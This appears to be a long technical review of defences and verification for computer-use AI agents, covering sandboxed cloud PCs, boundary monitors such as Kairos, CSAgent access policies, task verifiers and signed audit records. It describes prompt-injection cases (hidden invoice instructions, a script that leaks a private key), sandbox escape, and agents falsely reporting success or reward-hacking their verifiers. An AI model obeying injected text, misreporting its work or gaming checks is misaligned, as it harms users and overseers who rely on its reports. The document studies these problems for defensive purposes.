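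Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) presents Microsoft Execution Containers, a toolkit that lets developers set limits that Windows itself enforces. Process isolation restricts which files and network domains a program can access, and GitHub's command-line coding agent already uses it. Session isolation gives the agent a separate user account with its own desktop, clipboard and input devices. This should prevent a hostile window in the user's session from covering the agent's screen, as happened in Xu's timing attacks.

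Session isolation would suit a computer-use agent best, but Microsoft planned to support only non-interactive sessions in the first release. That seems to exclude an agent that has to click through a visible desktop. Microsoft also plans to add micro-VMs, small virtual machines that hardware helps isolate. It cites research showing that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes.

### Borrowing a cloud PC

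Windows 365 for Agents moves the agent off the user's computer altogether, onto a Windows cloud PC that Microsoft hosts. Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents* (2026) described the service in January, and it was generally available by June. Agents share a pool of machines, and a session works like this:

1. An administrator creates the pool, choosing its region, its size and the software image for each machine, and decides which agents may use it.
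2. The program that runs the agent checks out a machine, which can take up to 30 seconds.
3. The program connects to the machine through Microsoft's cloud. Both ends make outgoing connections, so the machine needs no inbound port that an attacker on the internet could try.
4. The agent works. Microsoft's platform applies its safeguards to each action and records it, and a person can watch a live video of the desktop.
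5. The program checks the machine back in, and Microsoft resets it.

The person watching can take over the mouse and keyboard at any time, for example to enter a password, and then return control to the agent. The platform always gives control to whoever asked for it last. Entering the password this way can keep it from the model, but the agent can still use the account after the person signs in.

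An agent can also have its own identity in Entra, Microsoft's sign-in service, so it doesn't need a person's password. Microsoft ties the agent's sign-in tokens to the machine, so a stolen token won't work elsewhere. However, the API ties the session to a human user unless the program supplies an extra token for the agent.

Administrators can also restrict the machine's network access. Another post titled *Windows 365 for Agents*, from Microsoft, describes filters based on web addresses and types of content. If the filter allowed only the shop's site, an injected instruction couldn't send the agent to the user's email or an attacker's server, but it could still make the agent order four kettles from the shop.

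Microsoft restores pooled machines to their original state and destroys all credentials and tokens after each session, not after each task. A session has no maximum length, and one MCP request every 30 minutes keeps it open. If a company runs several tasks in one session to avoid checking out a machine for each, a hostile file from the first task will still be there during the second. The reset also deletes unsaved work if a session ends unexpectedly, so Microsoft tells developers to save progress to outside storage, where a hostile file would survive the reset.

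| | Windows 365 for Agents | Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents | Claude on the user's own desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent works | A pooled cloud PC | A Windows desktop on AWS | The user's computer |
| What can remain afterwards | Work saved to outside storage | Files and application settings, if the administrator keeps them | Any change to the computer |
| Whose access it uses | Its own identity or a user's | An identity from the company's directory, where the desktops are joined to it | The user's, in approved applications |
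| How a person can intervene | Watch and take over | Watch and revoke access | Watch and press Esc |

Microsoft charges $0.40 an hour for a cloud PC in the United States, rounding up to a full hour, plus $5 a month for each machine that a customer wants instantly available. A five-minute kettle order could cost $0.40, about 1% of the kettle's price, if nothing else ran in that hour. Subscriptions may be a larger expense. Microsoft says that to join the preview, a company needed licences for Agent 365 and Intune, its management tools for agents and devices, and an Azure subscription. AWS's desktop price excludes the cost of the model.

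### Holding effects at the machine's boundary

Resetting the machine can't undo effects that have already left it. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) therefore places a monitor at the machine's boundary to check effects as they leave. The prototype runs a coding agent in a microVM with three channels to the outside: the user's working folder, the network, and a terminal that carries the task and the agent's reply. A tool call, a shell command and a script the agent has just written all reach the monitor as the same kinds of file operation and web request. The agent needs no modification, so Kairos can also contain closed-source agents.

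The first step of an attack can look like ordinary work, which makes it hard for the monitor to catch. In the paper's example, a setup guide tells the agent to add a script that runs automatically whenever the user saves a version of the code. Many projects legitimately use such scripts. This one tries to send the user's private key to an attacker, but that becomes apparent only when the script runs.

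Kairos can release an effect, refuse it, or defer the decision. It goes through three questions in order:

1. Does one of the operator's rules forbid the effect? If so, Kairos refuses it.
2. Does every value that steers the effect, such as a recipient or a web address, come from a trusted source?
3. May the data in the effect go to this destination?

If the answers to the last two are yes, Kairos releases the effect. Otherwise, it defers. For the second question, the monitor keeps a set T of all the values it has received from trusted sources, which can include the user's request. A value x passes if

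norm(x) = norm(t) for some t in T,

where norm removes spaces and differences in capitalisation. A delivery address taken from a review wouldn't match anything in T. If the policy counted the address as a steering value, Kairos would defer the order.

Kairos lets the agent keep working while a decision is pending, which is called speculative execution. It writes a pending file change to a temporary layer, where the agent can use it while the user's real folder stays the same. If a pending network request would change something, Kairos holds it at the network proxy and gives the agent a stand-in reply. This doesn't work for fetching a page, because the agent needs the contents, so the decision has to come before Kairos sends the request.

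A decision oracle must allow or reject each held effect before it can become irreversible. The oracle can be a person, but in the tests it was a separate language model without tools. It receives the user's task, the policy, the held effects and a record of what the agent has done since. In the example, the agent saves its work, the new script runs, and the policy blocks the script's attempt to send out the key. On that evidence, the oracle rejects the script, and Kairos discards it before it reaches the user's folder. The oracle can't allow anything the policy has blocked, and Kairos treats an unreadable answer from the oracle as a rejection.

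This design guarantees that no effect leaves through the monitored channels without a release, even if the agent is entirely hostile. The guarantee assumes that the virtual machine and monitor are sound and that no other channel exists. It also treats the company that runs the agent's model as trusted, so traffic to that company passes freely. The guarantee doesn't cover whether Kairos releases the right effects, because an attacker's text can reach the oracle as part of the evidence.

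Hempel and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo, with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 injection cases. They used GPT-4.1 as the agent and ran each configuration once.

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent (a model writes rules for each task's tool calls) | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
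| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
| Kairos, refusing everything it would defer | About the same as Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |

The last two rows suggest that the policy provides most of the security, while deferral and the oracle restore the agent's usefulness. In runs without an attack, the policy released 83% of effects, and the oracle wrongly refused only one of those that reached it.

Kairos showed two weaknesses in harder tests. On AgentDyn, where the agent has to work out its next steps as it goes, Kairos cut attack success from 37.8% to 1.7% of 560 cases, but the agent completed only 37.1% of tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% without a defence. Success also fell as tasks continued past more held effects. Tasks kept 90% of their success after one held effect and 62% after two or more.

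Attacks succeeded in 8.8% of 389 cases on AutoDojo, down from 52.4%. AutoDojo rewrites its injections over six rounds to get past the defence. The attacks that still succeeded exploited tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow a document. If a user asked for "the kettle my sister recommends in her email", the oracle might take any instruction in the email as the user's own.

None of these benchmarks used the microVM. They simulate their tools in memory, so the researchers wrote an adapter that passed each named call to the monitor. At the real boundary, Kairos gets only file paths, web addresses and data, which reveal less about what an action means than named calls do. The attack results therefore support the policy and the oracle more than the finished system, and they don't cover graphical agents.

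During a checkout, the agent could probably do little while its earlier effects are still on hold. The prototype can hold only one group of effects at a time, and another request that changes something forces a decision on that group. Filling a basket and entering an address usually takes several such requests, and the agent has to read the reply to each one to learn, for example, that delivery costs $15.

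The monitoring itself adds little delay, about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per request. The oracle raises token use by 17.7% without an attack and by 33.6% under attack.

### One policy for clicks, commands and calls

*Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes CSAgent, a system that controls an agent's actions based on what they mean. It treats button taps, shell commands and API calls all as functions, and decides whether each may run given what the user wants. If the user wants to "clean up temporary files", for example, the agent may delete a file only if it is in a temporary folder and old enough. If the user wants to "remove a specific file", the agent may delete only a file the user has named.

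Formally, let P(f, i) be the set of rules for function f under intent i, and let C be the current context, such as the user's request, the system's settings and the details of the action. CSAgent allows f if

every rule r in P(f, i) is true in C.

These rules apply to functions that are safe only under certain conditions. Harmless functions, such as reading the time, need no check, while dangerous ones, such as resetting the device, can require the user's confirmation.

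A language model drafts the rules while developers build or update an application, and the developers can correct them before anyone uses them. Gong and colleagues prefer this to writing new rules for each task because models are inconsistent. When they had a model generate policies for the same functions several times, the versions scored only about 0.76 out of 1 for similarity. During a run, a model only has to match the user's request to one of the listed intents and extract details such as a recipient.

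To check a tap or click, CSAgent first reads the tree of on-screen elements to find the one at the agent's coordinates, then looks up that element's identifier in the policy file. To build that file, a language model finds the source code that runs when a user presses each control, and a program traces what that code does. Developers therefore need the application's source code, and the prototype's graphical version covers only Android apps. CSAgent also couldn't check clicks over a remote link that carries only pixels, because it would have no tree to search.

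| Benchmark | Agent's actions | Attack success with CSAgent | Added delay | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | API calls | 1.97% | 48.46% | 33.57% |
| AgentBench | Shell commands | 0.11% | Under 5% | 200.03% |
| AndroidWorld | Taps and typing in apps | 1.21% | Under 5% | 6.55% |

Without a defence, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 47.18% of the time. The paper's headline figure of 99.36% of attacks blocked by CSAgent comes from a geometric mean of the three attack success rates, which gives extra weight to the lowest. An ordinary average gives 98.9%. The headline delay of 6.83% is more misleading, since an ordinary average would be at least 16%.

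Of the three benchmarks, only AgentDojo tested injections against a working agent. For the other two, Gong and colleagues paired user requests with actions that didn't fit them and recorded whether CSAgent blocked the actions. It blocked every one after they revised the policies once, but that is weak evidence if, as seems likely, they revised the policies in response to the same cases.

CSAgent also reduced the number of tasks the agent completed, by 9.33% on average. On AgentDojo under attack, the completion rate fell from 53.75% to 35.48%, largely because the researchers treated email and web content as untrusted and CSAgent blocked actions that depended on it. The researchers ended a task whenever a check failed, whereas in normal use CSAgent would ask the user or let the agent try again.

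This scheme can enforce a spending limit more easily for some actions than for others. A rule can check the price in a named call, but a tap on "Buy" doesn't include a price, and CSAgent's sources of context don't obviously include a total shown on the screen.

CSAgent also relies on the program that runs the agent to request a check before every action. If the agent runs a script, CSAgent may check the command that starts it but not each thing the script does. Kairos would catch the script's effects on files and the network but have less information about their purpose. Hempel and colleagues regard the two kinds of check as complementary, and a desktop agent could use both.

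### A clean machine with a company login

An agent working for a company needs access to its systems. Microsoft gives agents single sign-on to business applications and data, so they can use these "just like a human user". AWS lets them work under a company's existing directory identities, with the same access rules as employees.

Suppose an agent on a freshly reset cloud PC is processing invoices and follows instructions hidden in one of them to change a supplier's bank details. The request comes from an approved machine and an authorised account, and goes to a permitted address. Microsoft then resets the machine, which removes the hostile invoice from it, but the false bank details stay in the accounting system.

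Hempel and colleagues call isolation necessary but not sufficient, because it determines where a monitor can stop an effect but not which effects it should stop. Narrower access helps. A company can give an agent its own account, let it read invoices but not edit supplier records, and route every change of bank details to a person. But an agent whose job is to update those records needs the permission an attacker would want to use, so the company has to confirm each change with the supplier by some other means.

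## How can anyone tell whether the agent did the task?

When a run ends, the agent usually reports that it has finished the task, for example that it has ordered a kettle for $39 and the shop will send it to the user's home. This report can be wrong, because the model that wrote it may have misread a page or missed a button. A verifier is a program or model that judges after the run whether the agent did the task. Its accuracy is limited by the evidence it can access.

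### What the agent's report is worth

When agents fail a task, they often report success. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) examines 125 tasks that a system of parallel agents failed. In 111 of them (89%), the system reported success although the final state was wrong. In the other 14, it gave up openly or ran out of budget.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) measures how often a claim of completion is false when something has gone wrong on the site. Four of six text-based agents claimed completion in at least 99% of such runs, and between 54% and 85% of those claims were false. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 claimed completion in only about 65% of runs, but 55% and 58% of their claims were still false. The researchers designed these tasks to be hard, so completion claims on ordinary tasks should be more reliable.

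Some failures give no warning. In one of these tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item bought on Amazon. The test software blocked the request and returned a fake success message, and the agent finished without checking the order's status. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) describes desktop agents that worked through a plausible series of menus and dialogs, then declared success without checking that the program had saved or exported the file.

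*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such failure. A user asked an agent to turn on Ubuntu's "Do Not Disturb" mode. The agent opened the notification panel and clicked the switch, but the panel closed and the next screenshot showed only the desktop. None of the screenshots showed whether the switch had moved, yet the agent reported success. A second agent, acting as the verifier, couldn't tell from the screenshots whether the mode was on, so it reopened the panel on the machine, saw that the switch was still off, and confirmed this with shell commands.

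Agents also claim to have finished tasks they have only partly done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested this with file reviews instead of a graphical interface. Agents claimed a complete review about as often when they had read less than a tenth of the files as when they had read nearly all of them. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), one agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its code to the wrong branch and reported "Done", so the change request it was meant to update stayed as it was.

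Training may encourage false claims. OpenAI attributed those made by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* suggests a similar cause for its results but didn't test that explanation.

### Three separate questions

"Did the agent do the task?" combines three questions, and a run can pass on one and fail on another:

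| What happened | Was the goal reached? | Was the process sound? | Did anything else change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ordered the right kettle for $39 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The kettle was sold out, and the agent said so | No | Yes | No |
| The agent ordered the right kettle without the confirmation the user had asked for | Yes | No | No |
| The agent ordered the right kettle and signed the user up for a newsletter | Yes | Partly | Yes |

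A company that trains agents needs the second answer, because an agent shouldn't learn to avoid a good method just because a shop ran out of stock. The user mostly needs the first and third.

### Five sources of evidence

| Source | What it can show about the kettle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's final message | What the agent says it ordered | Whether any of it happened |
| The action log | That the agent clicked where "Place order" was | Whether the shop accepted the order |
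| Recorded screenshots | The basket, the total and the confirmation page | Anything off the screen or after the last image |
| The live screen | The order in the account's history now | What the account looked like before the run |
| Stored files and databases | The recorded item, quantity and address | How the agent got there |

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides evidence of whether an agent did its task into two classes. Attested evidence is an observation of the actual state, such as a saved file or a screenshot taken after a click. Asserted evidence records what the agent intended or claimed. A screenshot from before the click counts as asserted, because it shows only what the agent was about to do. Asserted evidence can suggest where to look, but it can't establish by itself that the agent met a requirement.

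Screenshots add a lot to a text log. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), two models reviewed 150 runs that benchmarks had marked as failures. Without the screenshots, one model changed 12 of its verdicts and the other changed 13. One model recognised only 8 successful runs instead of 14, and the other recognised 6 instead of 10.

Reading the agent's own account of its work can make a judge more or less accurate. Cui and colleagues compared a judge that saw only screenshots with one that also read the agent's actions and comments. The extra text raised the judge's accuracy from 83.7% to 84.7% when the agent was fairly capable, but lowered it from 86.7% to 85.3% when the agent was weak and its comments contained more false statements.

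Screenshots can't show a decisive change that leaves the pixels identical, as in Xu's attacks on web pages. In long runs, one important image may be hard to find among hundreds. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tests judges on long runs, with 523 successful and 850 failed examples, including one with 195 steps.

### A rubric and every screenshot

Microsoft's Universal Verifier works from the recording alone, but it examines every image in it. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe the procedure:

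1. A language model writes a rubric, a list of criteria worth points, from the user's request. It doesn't see the run.
2. A model scores every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion.
3. For each criterion, the verifier keeps the few most relevant screenshots and extracts evidence from them.
4. It scores the rubric twice, first from the action log alone and then with the screenshots. A difference between the two can expose a claim the agent invented. If the agent's account conflicts with a screenshot, the screenshot prevails.
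5. A separate pass searches for side effects that the rubric didn't anticipate.
6. The verifier decides whether the agent reached the goal, then identifies the steps at which it went wrong.

The second step produces a table of scores, with a row for each screenshot and a column for each criterion. In the kettle task, an early screenshot might score highly for "find a kettle under $50" and a late one for "place one order". In one run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the verifier selected ten screenshots for close analysis and made 65 model calls. Older judges either put dozens of screenshots into one request or used only the last few.

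The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned:

r_proc = (sum of points earned) / (sum of points available)

Both sums include only the criteria that apply. If the request is "buy the steel kettle, or the glass one if it's sold out", the criterion for the glass kettle doesn't count when the steel one is available. A process counts as sound if it scores at least 0.8. The outcome is a separate yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Rosset and colleagues assume that users will forgive a price rounded from $5.95 to $6, but not a warranty they didn't ask for.

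Better rubrics accounted for roughly half of the verifier's improvement during development. When one model call both wrote and scored the rubric, the model tended to write criteria that the agent had already met. Other early rubrics included requirements the user had never stated. For a request to find a concert and some songs by its performers, the rubric required ticket prices and web links, so it failed a run that had done everything the user wanted. Early rubrics could also penalise one mistake several times. Under the revised scheme, an agent that chose the wrong kettle would lose points for that choice, but not for then adding that kettle to the basket.

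Checking for side effects needs a separate pass because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do. In one run, the user asked the agent only to compare two shops' delivery times for a car part, but it also added the part to a shopping cart. For a side effect like this, the verifier marks the outcome as failed but deducts only some of the process points.

### How often people agree with the Universal Verifier

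Rosset and colleagues published CUAVerifierBench to compare verifiers with human judgment. It has 140 runs labelled by in-house experts and 106 labelled by annotators from the company Browserbase. The table gives results for judging the outcome of a run. The false-positive rate is the share of failed runs that a verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of successful runs that it rejects.

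| Verifier and model | False positives, in-house | False negatives, in-house | False positives, Browserbase | False negatives, Browserbase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

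A newer model made the older judges stricter, but they also rejected more good runs. The Universal Verifier accepts fewer bad runs than any of them, though it still rejects almost a third of the good ones. Its process verdicts are less reliable on the Browserbase runs, where it accepted 20% of the runs that people considered unsound.

The true false positive rate is probably higher than 1%, because the researchers refined the verifier over 32 experiments by checking how well it agreed with the in-house labels. The rates in the paper also imply that this set contains only about 59 failed runs, so even zero false positives would be compatible with a true rate of about 5%.

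The Browserbase figures have a different weakness, because the annotators gave the labels behind them after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict. They had first judged each run without it. Rosset and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance, so a κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Between the verifier and the annotators, κ was 0.39 for the annotators' first judgments and 0.63 for their judgments after seeing the verdict. Between two annotators working without the verdict, it was 0.57. The later judgments therefore support the paper's conclusion that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, but the first judgments do not.

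The annotators changed 34 outcome judgments, 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator had marked a search for the cheapest used Porsche of a certain type as a success because the agent had set the right filters, but the verifier found a cheaper car in the same results. Corrections like this suggest that many of the early disagreements were human errors, although some annotators may have deferred to the verifier. The verifier had rejected 62% of the runs that annotators first labeled as successes, but accepted only 5% of those they first labeled as failures.

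All 246 runs came from one small agent, Fara-7B. A stronger agent's mistakes could be harder to spot.

AgentRewardBench, an earlier test of verifiers, covers more agents, with 1,302 expert-labeled runs by four models on five benchmarks. According to Rosset and colleagues, none of its model judges exceeded 70% precision, so at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted had failed. The labels are open to dispute. An expert on Rosset's team reviewed 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators had marked as successes and rejected eight.

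Changing the verifier can change an agent's score more than switching to a new model would. GPT-5 completed 90.6% of WebVoyager's tasks according to the benchmark's own judge, but 71.0% according to the Universal Verifier.

### Inspecting the machine

A verifier with access to the machine can check more than the recording, as in the "Do Not Disturb" case. VeriCUA, from Google and the University of Hong Kong, starts once the agent has stopped. It first finds out which applications, folders and databases exist, then writes its list of requirements. The Universal Verifier writes its rubric without seeing the run so that the rubric won't favour the agent. To reduce the same risk, VeriCUA requires every mandatory item to follow from the user's request and uses what it finds on the machine only to decide where to look.

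VeriCUA then chooses its own checks. It can take a new screenshot, read a file or query an application's database, and each result influences what it checks next. Fixed rules turn the findings into a verdict:

- A requirement is met if at least one piece of attested evidence from stored data supports it.
- It is unmet if two separate checks contradict it.
- Otherwise, it is unknown.

VeriCUA judges a run successful if every mandatory requirement is met and failed if any is unmet. If none is unmet but some are unknown, it abstains. In one example, a user asked for a single video and the agent recorded three clips. Two other verifiers accepted the run, but VeriCUA read the phone's media records and rejected it.

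A verifier that can operate a machine might change the evidence or do damage. VeriCUA can therefore use only a fixed list of read operations, and it checks the stored data it relies on for changes by comparing that data before and after each check. Cui and colleagues' verifier can also click and run commands. In their read-only tests, they restrained it with instructions and a second model, which is a weaker safeguard.

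Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with a model that judges only the final screenshot and with a program that a model writes for each task. They used Gemini 3 Flash for all three and counted VeriCUA's abstentions as rejections.

| Environment | False positives, screenshot judge | False positives, generated program | False positives, VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
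| OSWorld (desktops) | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

The screenshot judge is a weak baseline because it isn't given the rest of the run. It is more useful to compare VeriCUA with and without access to stored data. On AndroidWorld, it reached a verdict on 45% of runs using the graphical interface alone, and on 82% when it could also read files and databases. The share of good runs it accepted rose from 57.6% to 87.9%, and false positives stayed at three.

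VeriCUA has less of an advantage when only a recording is available. Of 1,019 recorded runs with human labels, it judged 87.2% correctly, while a single call to Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model than Gemini 3 Flash, judged 89.7% correctly. On the 284 hardest recordings, both were right about 70% of the time. VeriCUA is also slower, taking about 97 seconds per run on AndroidWorld, compared with 60 for the generated program.

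### What the error rates mean for 1,000 runs

Suppose a company has 1,000 runs, of which 600 truly succeeded. On OSWorld, VeriCUA accepted 71.3% of the successful runs (its recall), and the screenshot judge accepted 75.0%. With those rates and the false-positive rates above, the company would get:

| Verifier | Good runs accepted | Bad runs accepted | Bad share of accepted runs | Good runs not accepted |
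|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot judge | 450 | 112 | 19.9% | 150 |
| VeriCUA | 428 | 56 | 11.6% | 172 |

VeriCUA accepts half as many bad runs and 22 fewer good ones. If it abstained as often as it did on OSWorld, it would give no verdict on about 220 of the 1,000 runs, and a person could check those first.

The bad share also depends on the agent. Let π be the share of runs that truly succeed, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Then the share of accepted runs that are bad is

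(1 − π)f / (πr + (1 − π)f).

If only 200 of the 1,000 runs had succeeded, 44% of the runs VeriCUA accepted would have been failures. With 900 successes, about 2% would have been. A verifier's acceptance is therefore more reliable when the agent succeeds more often, as long as the better agent's failures aren't also harder to detect.

For a purchase, a wrong rejection can do as much harm as a wrong acceptance. If the verifier rejects a successful order and the agent tries again, the user gets the item twice. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a verifier's rejection makes an agent continue working. The study first tested 44 verifier programs on cases with known outcomes. Of the 33 that made no errors there, 32 led to a correct result in both of their runs with an agent, compared with only one of the 11 that made errors. In some of these runs, the agent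 had already finished correctly but spoiled the result after a wrong rejection. After a rejected purchase, the next step should be to check the order history before ordering again.

### Comparing the database before and after

Searching a recording for side effects finds only those that left a visible trace. Awadallah and colleagues could check more thoroughly when they trained Fara-1.5, because they controlled the databases of the imitation websites it practised on. Their software copies the database before and after each run and lists every row that differs. A language model then judges whether the agent made the change the user asked for and no others.

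If the task is to order a kettle, the list of database changes should contain one new order for one kettle, totaling $39. A second order or a newsletter subscription would appear as an extra row, even if nobody had thought to check for it. If the task is only to find information, the researchers compare the agent's answer with one prepared in advance. They report that the database comparison produces fewer wrong labels than the Universal Verifier, but they give no figure. A model still has to interpret the differences.

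Many benchmark checkers test only whether the requested result exists. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) notes that its own checkers would pass an agent that also created a second record or changed something unrelated. It therefore also audits every state-changing request in 5,825 runs. Duplicate records were rare. But on 12 tasks in the business platform ServiceNow, one agent's most frequent change was to create a script that runs on the server with all the privileges of the agent's login. Checking the requested record would not reveal such a script.

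The copy from before the run also matters when the user wants something to stay the same. In one of Ning and colleagues' tasks, the agent must assign a work item to someone without changing the item's status. A model wrote a verifier program for a case where the status was "Active" and hard-coded that word. When the item started as "Dormant", the program rejected an agent that had left the status alone and accepted one that had changed it to "Active". Similarly, a program that checks repeat kettle orders could keep accepting the user's old address after they move.

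### When the checker is wrong

Every error rate above depends on reference answers, which contain errors too. Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks and found that 23 (15.3%) were not the agent's fault. In 16 of these, the agent had completed the task but the checker rejected it. The other seven came from impossible tasks, such as reporting the battery level of a virtual machine without a battery. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 22%.

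Cui and colleagues found more errors in OSWorld-Verified. Two researchers agreed that 34 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 had succeeded even though the test scripts marked them as failures. One script rejected "Mount Huashan.jpg" as a name for a photo of that mountain because its list of accepted names contained only "Huashan Mountain.jpg" and similar variants. Counting these runs as successes would raise the agent's success rate on the 361 tasks from the official 55.9% to about 65%.

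Dong and colleagues didn't review runs that the benchmarks had passed, but Cui and colleagues did and found no false successes among the passing runs they reviewed. The passing runs may still have done damage that the scripts didn't check for, as in Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's experiment.

Sun and colleagues estimate that OSWorld's official checker had wrongly failed about 18 of the 28 runs counted as VeriCUA's false positives. Without those runs, VeriCUA's false-positive rate would be about 5.5% (10 of 183), and in the example of 1,000 runs it might accept about 22 bad runs instead of 56. The screenshot judge probably accepted some of the same 18 runs, but even if it accepted all of them, its corrected rate would still be about 21%.

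### Records that outsiders can't read

A real shop won't let a user's verifier copy its database, so the nearest substitute is to check the order history after the run. In a similar example from Cui and colleagues, the agent has to search for a book, order it and pay, while the verifier only has to find the book on the order page. In their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.9% of OSWorld tasks as the agent, and as the verifier it matched the benchmark's own labels on 83.1% of runs.

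The order page is better evidence than the agent's message or the confirmation screen in the recording, because the shop generates it from its own records each time someone opens it. A signed receipt would be stronger. However, the order page shows only what the shop chooses to display, so it might list the kettle and the total but not a marketing permission that the agent accepted along the way. To check for that, someone would have to think of having the verifier open the account's privacy settings.

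A verifier that opens the order page needs the user's login, which gives it some of the agent's ambient authority. It may also read the same untrusted content. An attacker could write a product review designed to make the verifier judge the order correct, and none of the error rates above come from tests with such an attacker. A verifier that can only read the order page could do less harm if misled, but its verdict could still be wrong.

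### Agents trained against their verifier

Developers also use verifiers to train agents, by rewarding the runs that a verifier accepts. Cui and colleagues trained a small agent, UI-TARS, on 6,000 practice tasks, using their verifier to assign rewards. Its success rate on the OSWorld-Verified benchmark rose from 22.4% to 34.3%, 3.8 points higher than with the next best verifier. The benchmark's own scripts measured the result, so the agent had not just learned to satisfy the verifier that trained it.

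However, training also rewards every failure that the verifier wrongly accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses conditions under which an agent's reward rises while its real performance falls. In the notation above, the verifier accepts a share πr + (1 − π)f of runs. With π = 0.6 and VeriCUA's OSWorld rates, that is 48%. Suppose training makes the agent's failures more convincing, so that f rises from 13.9% to 40%, while the real success rate, π, falls from 60% to 50%. The verifier would then accept 56% of runs, so the agent would appear to have improved.

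Researchers have observed milder versions of this. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent in training learned to write outputs that overwhelmed the model judging them, which then accepted failed runs. An extra check on the style of the outputs stopped this behavior. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a weak and a strong verifier on medical and scientific writing tasks. With the weak verifier, the reward rose sharply while scores from a panel of other models rose much less. With the strong verifier, the two scores rose together, but the panel still unanimously rejected 15% to 28% of the criteria the verifier newly credited.

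A developer can reduce the risk by grading the finished agent with a different verifier from the one used in training. Awadallah and colleagues did this only partly for Fara-1.5. They used the Universal Verifier to select training runs from live websites, and one of their three browser benchmarks, WebTailBench, uses a judge from the same project. The overlap doesn't seem to have inflated the WebTailBench score much, since the middle-sized Fara-1.5 model improved on Fara-7B by 8.2 points there, compared with 13.1 and 29.3 points on the two benchmarks with other judges.

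## What record ties an effect to the agent that caused it?

Suppose the user finds two kettles in the shop's order history. A verifier can establish that the task went wrong, but not necessarily why. The agent may have pressed "Place order" twice, a script it ran may have sent the second order, or someone else in the household may have used the same account. To settle this, a record has to show how the order was placed, which agent was behind it, and what permission that agent had. The record also has to be credible to someone who doesn't trust the agent's operator, such as a shop deciding whether to give a refund.

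### What a video or a signed log can miss

An operator might keep a video of the session and a log of the mediation layer's decisions. The layer can sign each log entry so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. Neither record is enough in these cases:

| What happened | Session video | Signed log |
|---|---|---|
| The shop accepted the order, but the confirmation page never loaded | A click on "Place order", then an error page | One order allowed |
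| The shop's server failed before it recorded the order | A click on "Place order", then an error page | One order allowed |
| A script placed the order while the browser stayed on the basket page | The basket | Nothing, if the script bypassed the layer |

The first two cases leave identical records, although the user bought a kettle in only one of them. The signature proves who wrote the entry, but the entry records a decision made before the shop did anything.

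A signed entry can also describe the wrong action. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) discusses CATP, an earlier system for signing audit records. Tests of CATP showed that a valid signature doesn't guarantee that the entry matches what the policy checked, and that two different commands can become identical when software simplifies them before signing. If the software dropped the quantity, for example, orders for one kettle and for four would produce the same entry.

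### A ticket for one route

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol for agents that can produce the same effect through a graphical interface, a command line, an API, a script or an MCP tool. In their example, an agent is allowed to grant someone read access to one code repository. The dialog for granting access has a guard, but an equivalent command reaches the same database through an unregistered handler.

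If a shop adopted the protocol, a kettle order would go like this:

1. The shop starts from the database where an order becomes permanent and works backwards to every button, command, API address, script and MCP tool that can reach it. A program confirms that each of these routes passes through a checkpoint.
2. When the agent tries to order, software for that route turns the request into a common description with ten fields, including who is acting, the operation, the recipient and the quantity. It fills in any default settings first. A click on "Place order" and a named call for the same purchase therefore produce the same description.
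3. A broker, which is a trusted program separate from the agent, compares the description with what the user has authorised. If they agree, it reads the current state of the shop's records and issues a ticket for this order, by this agent, through this route.
4. A component next to the database works out the description again and compares it, along with the current state of the records, with the ticket. It refuses the order if the kettle's record has changed or the user's permission has expired.
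5. The database records the order and uses up the ticket in a single step. It returns a receipt that identifies the ticket, the request, the route, and the state of the records before and after.

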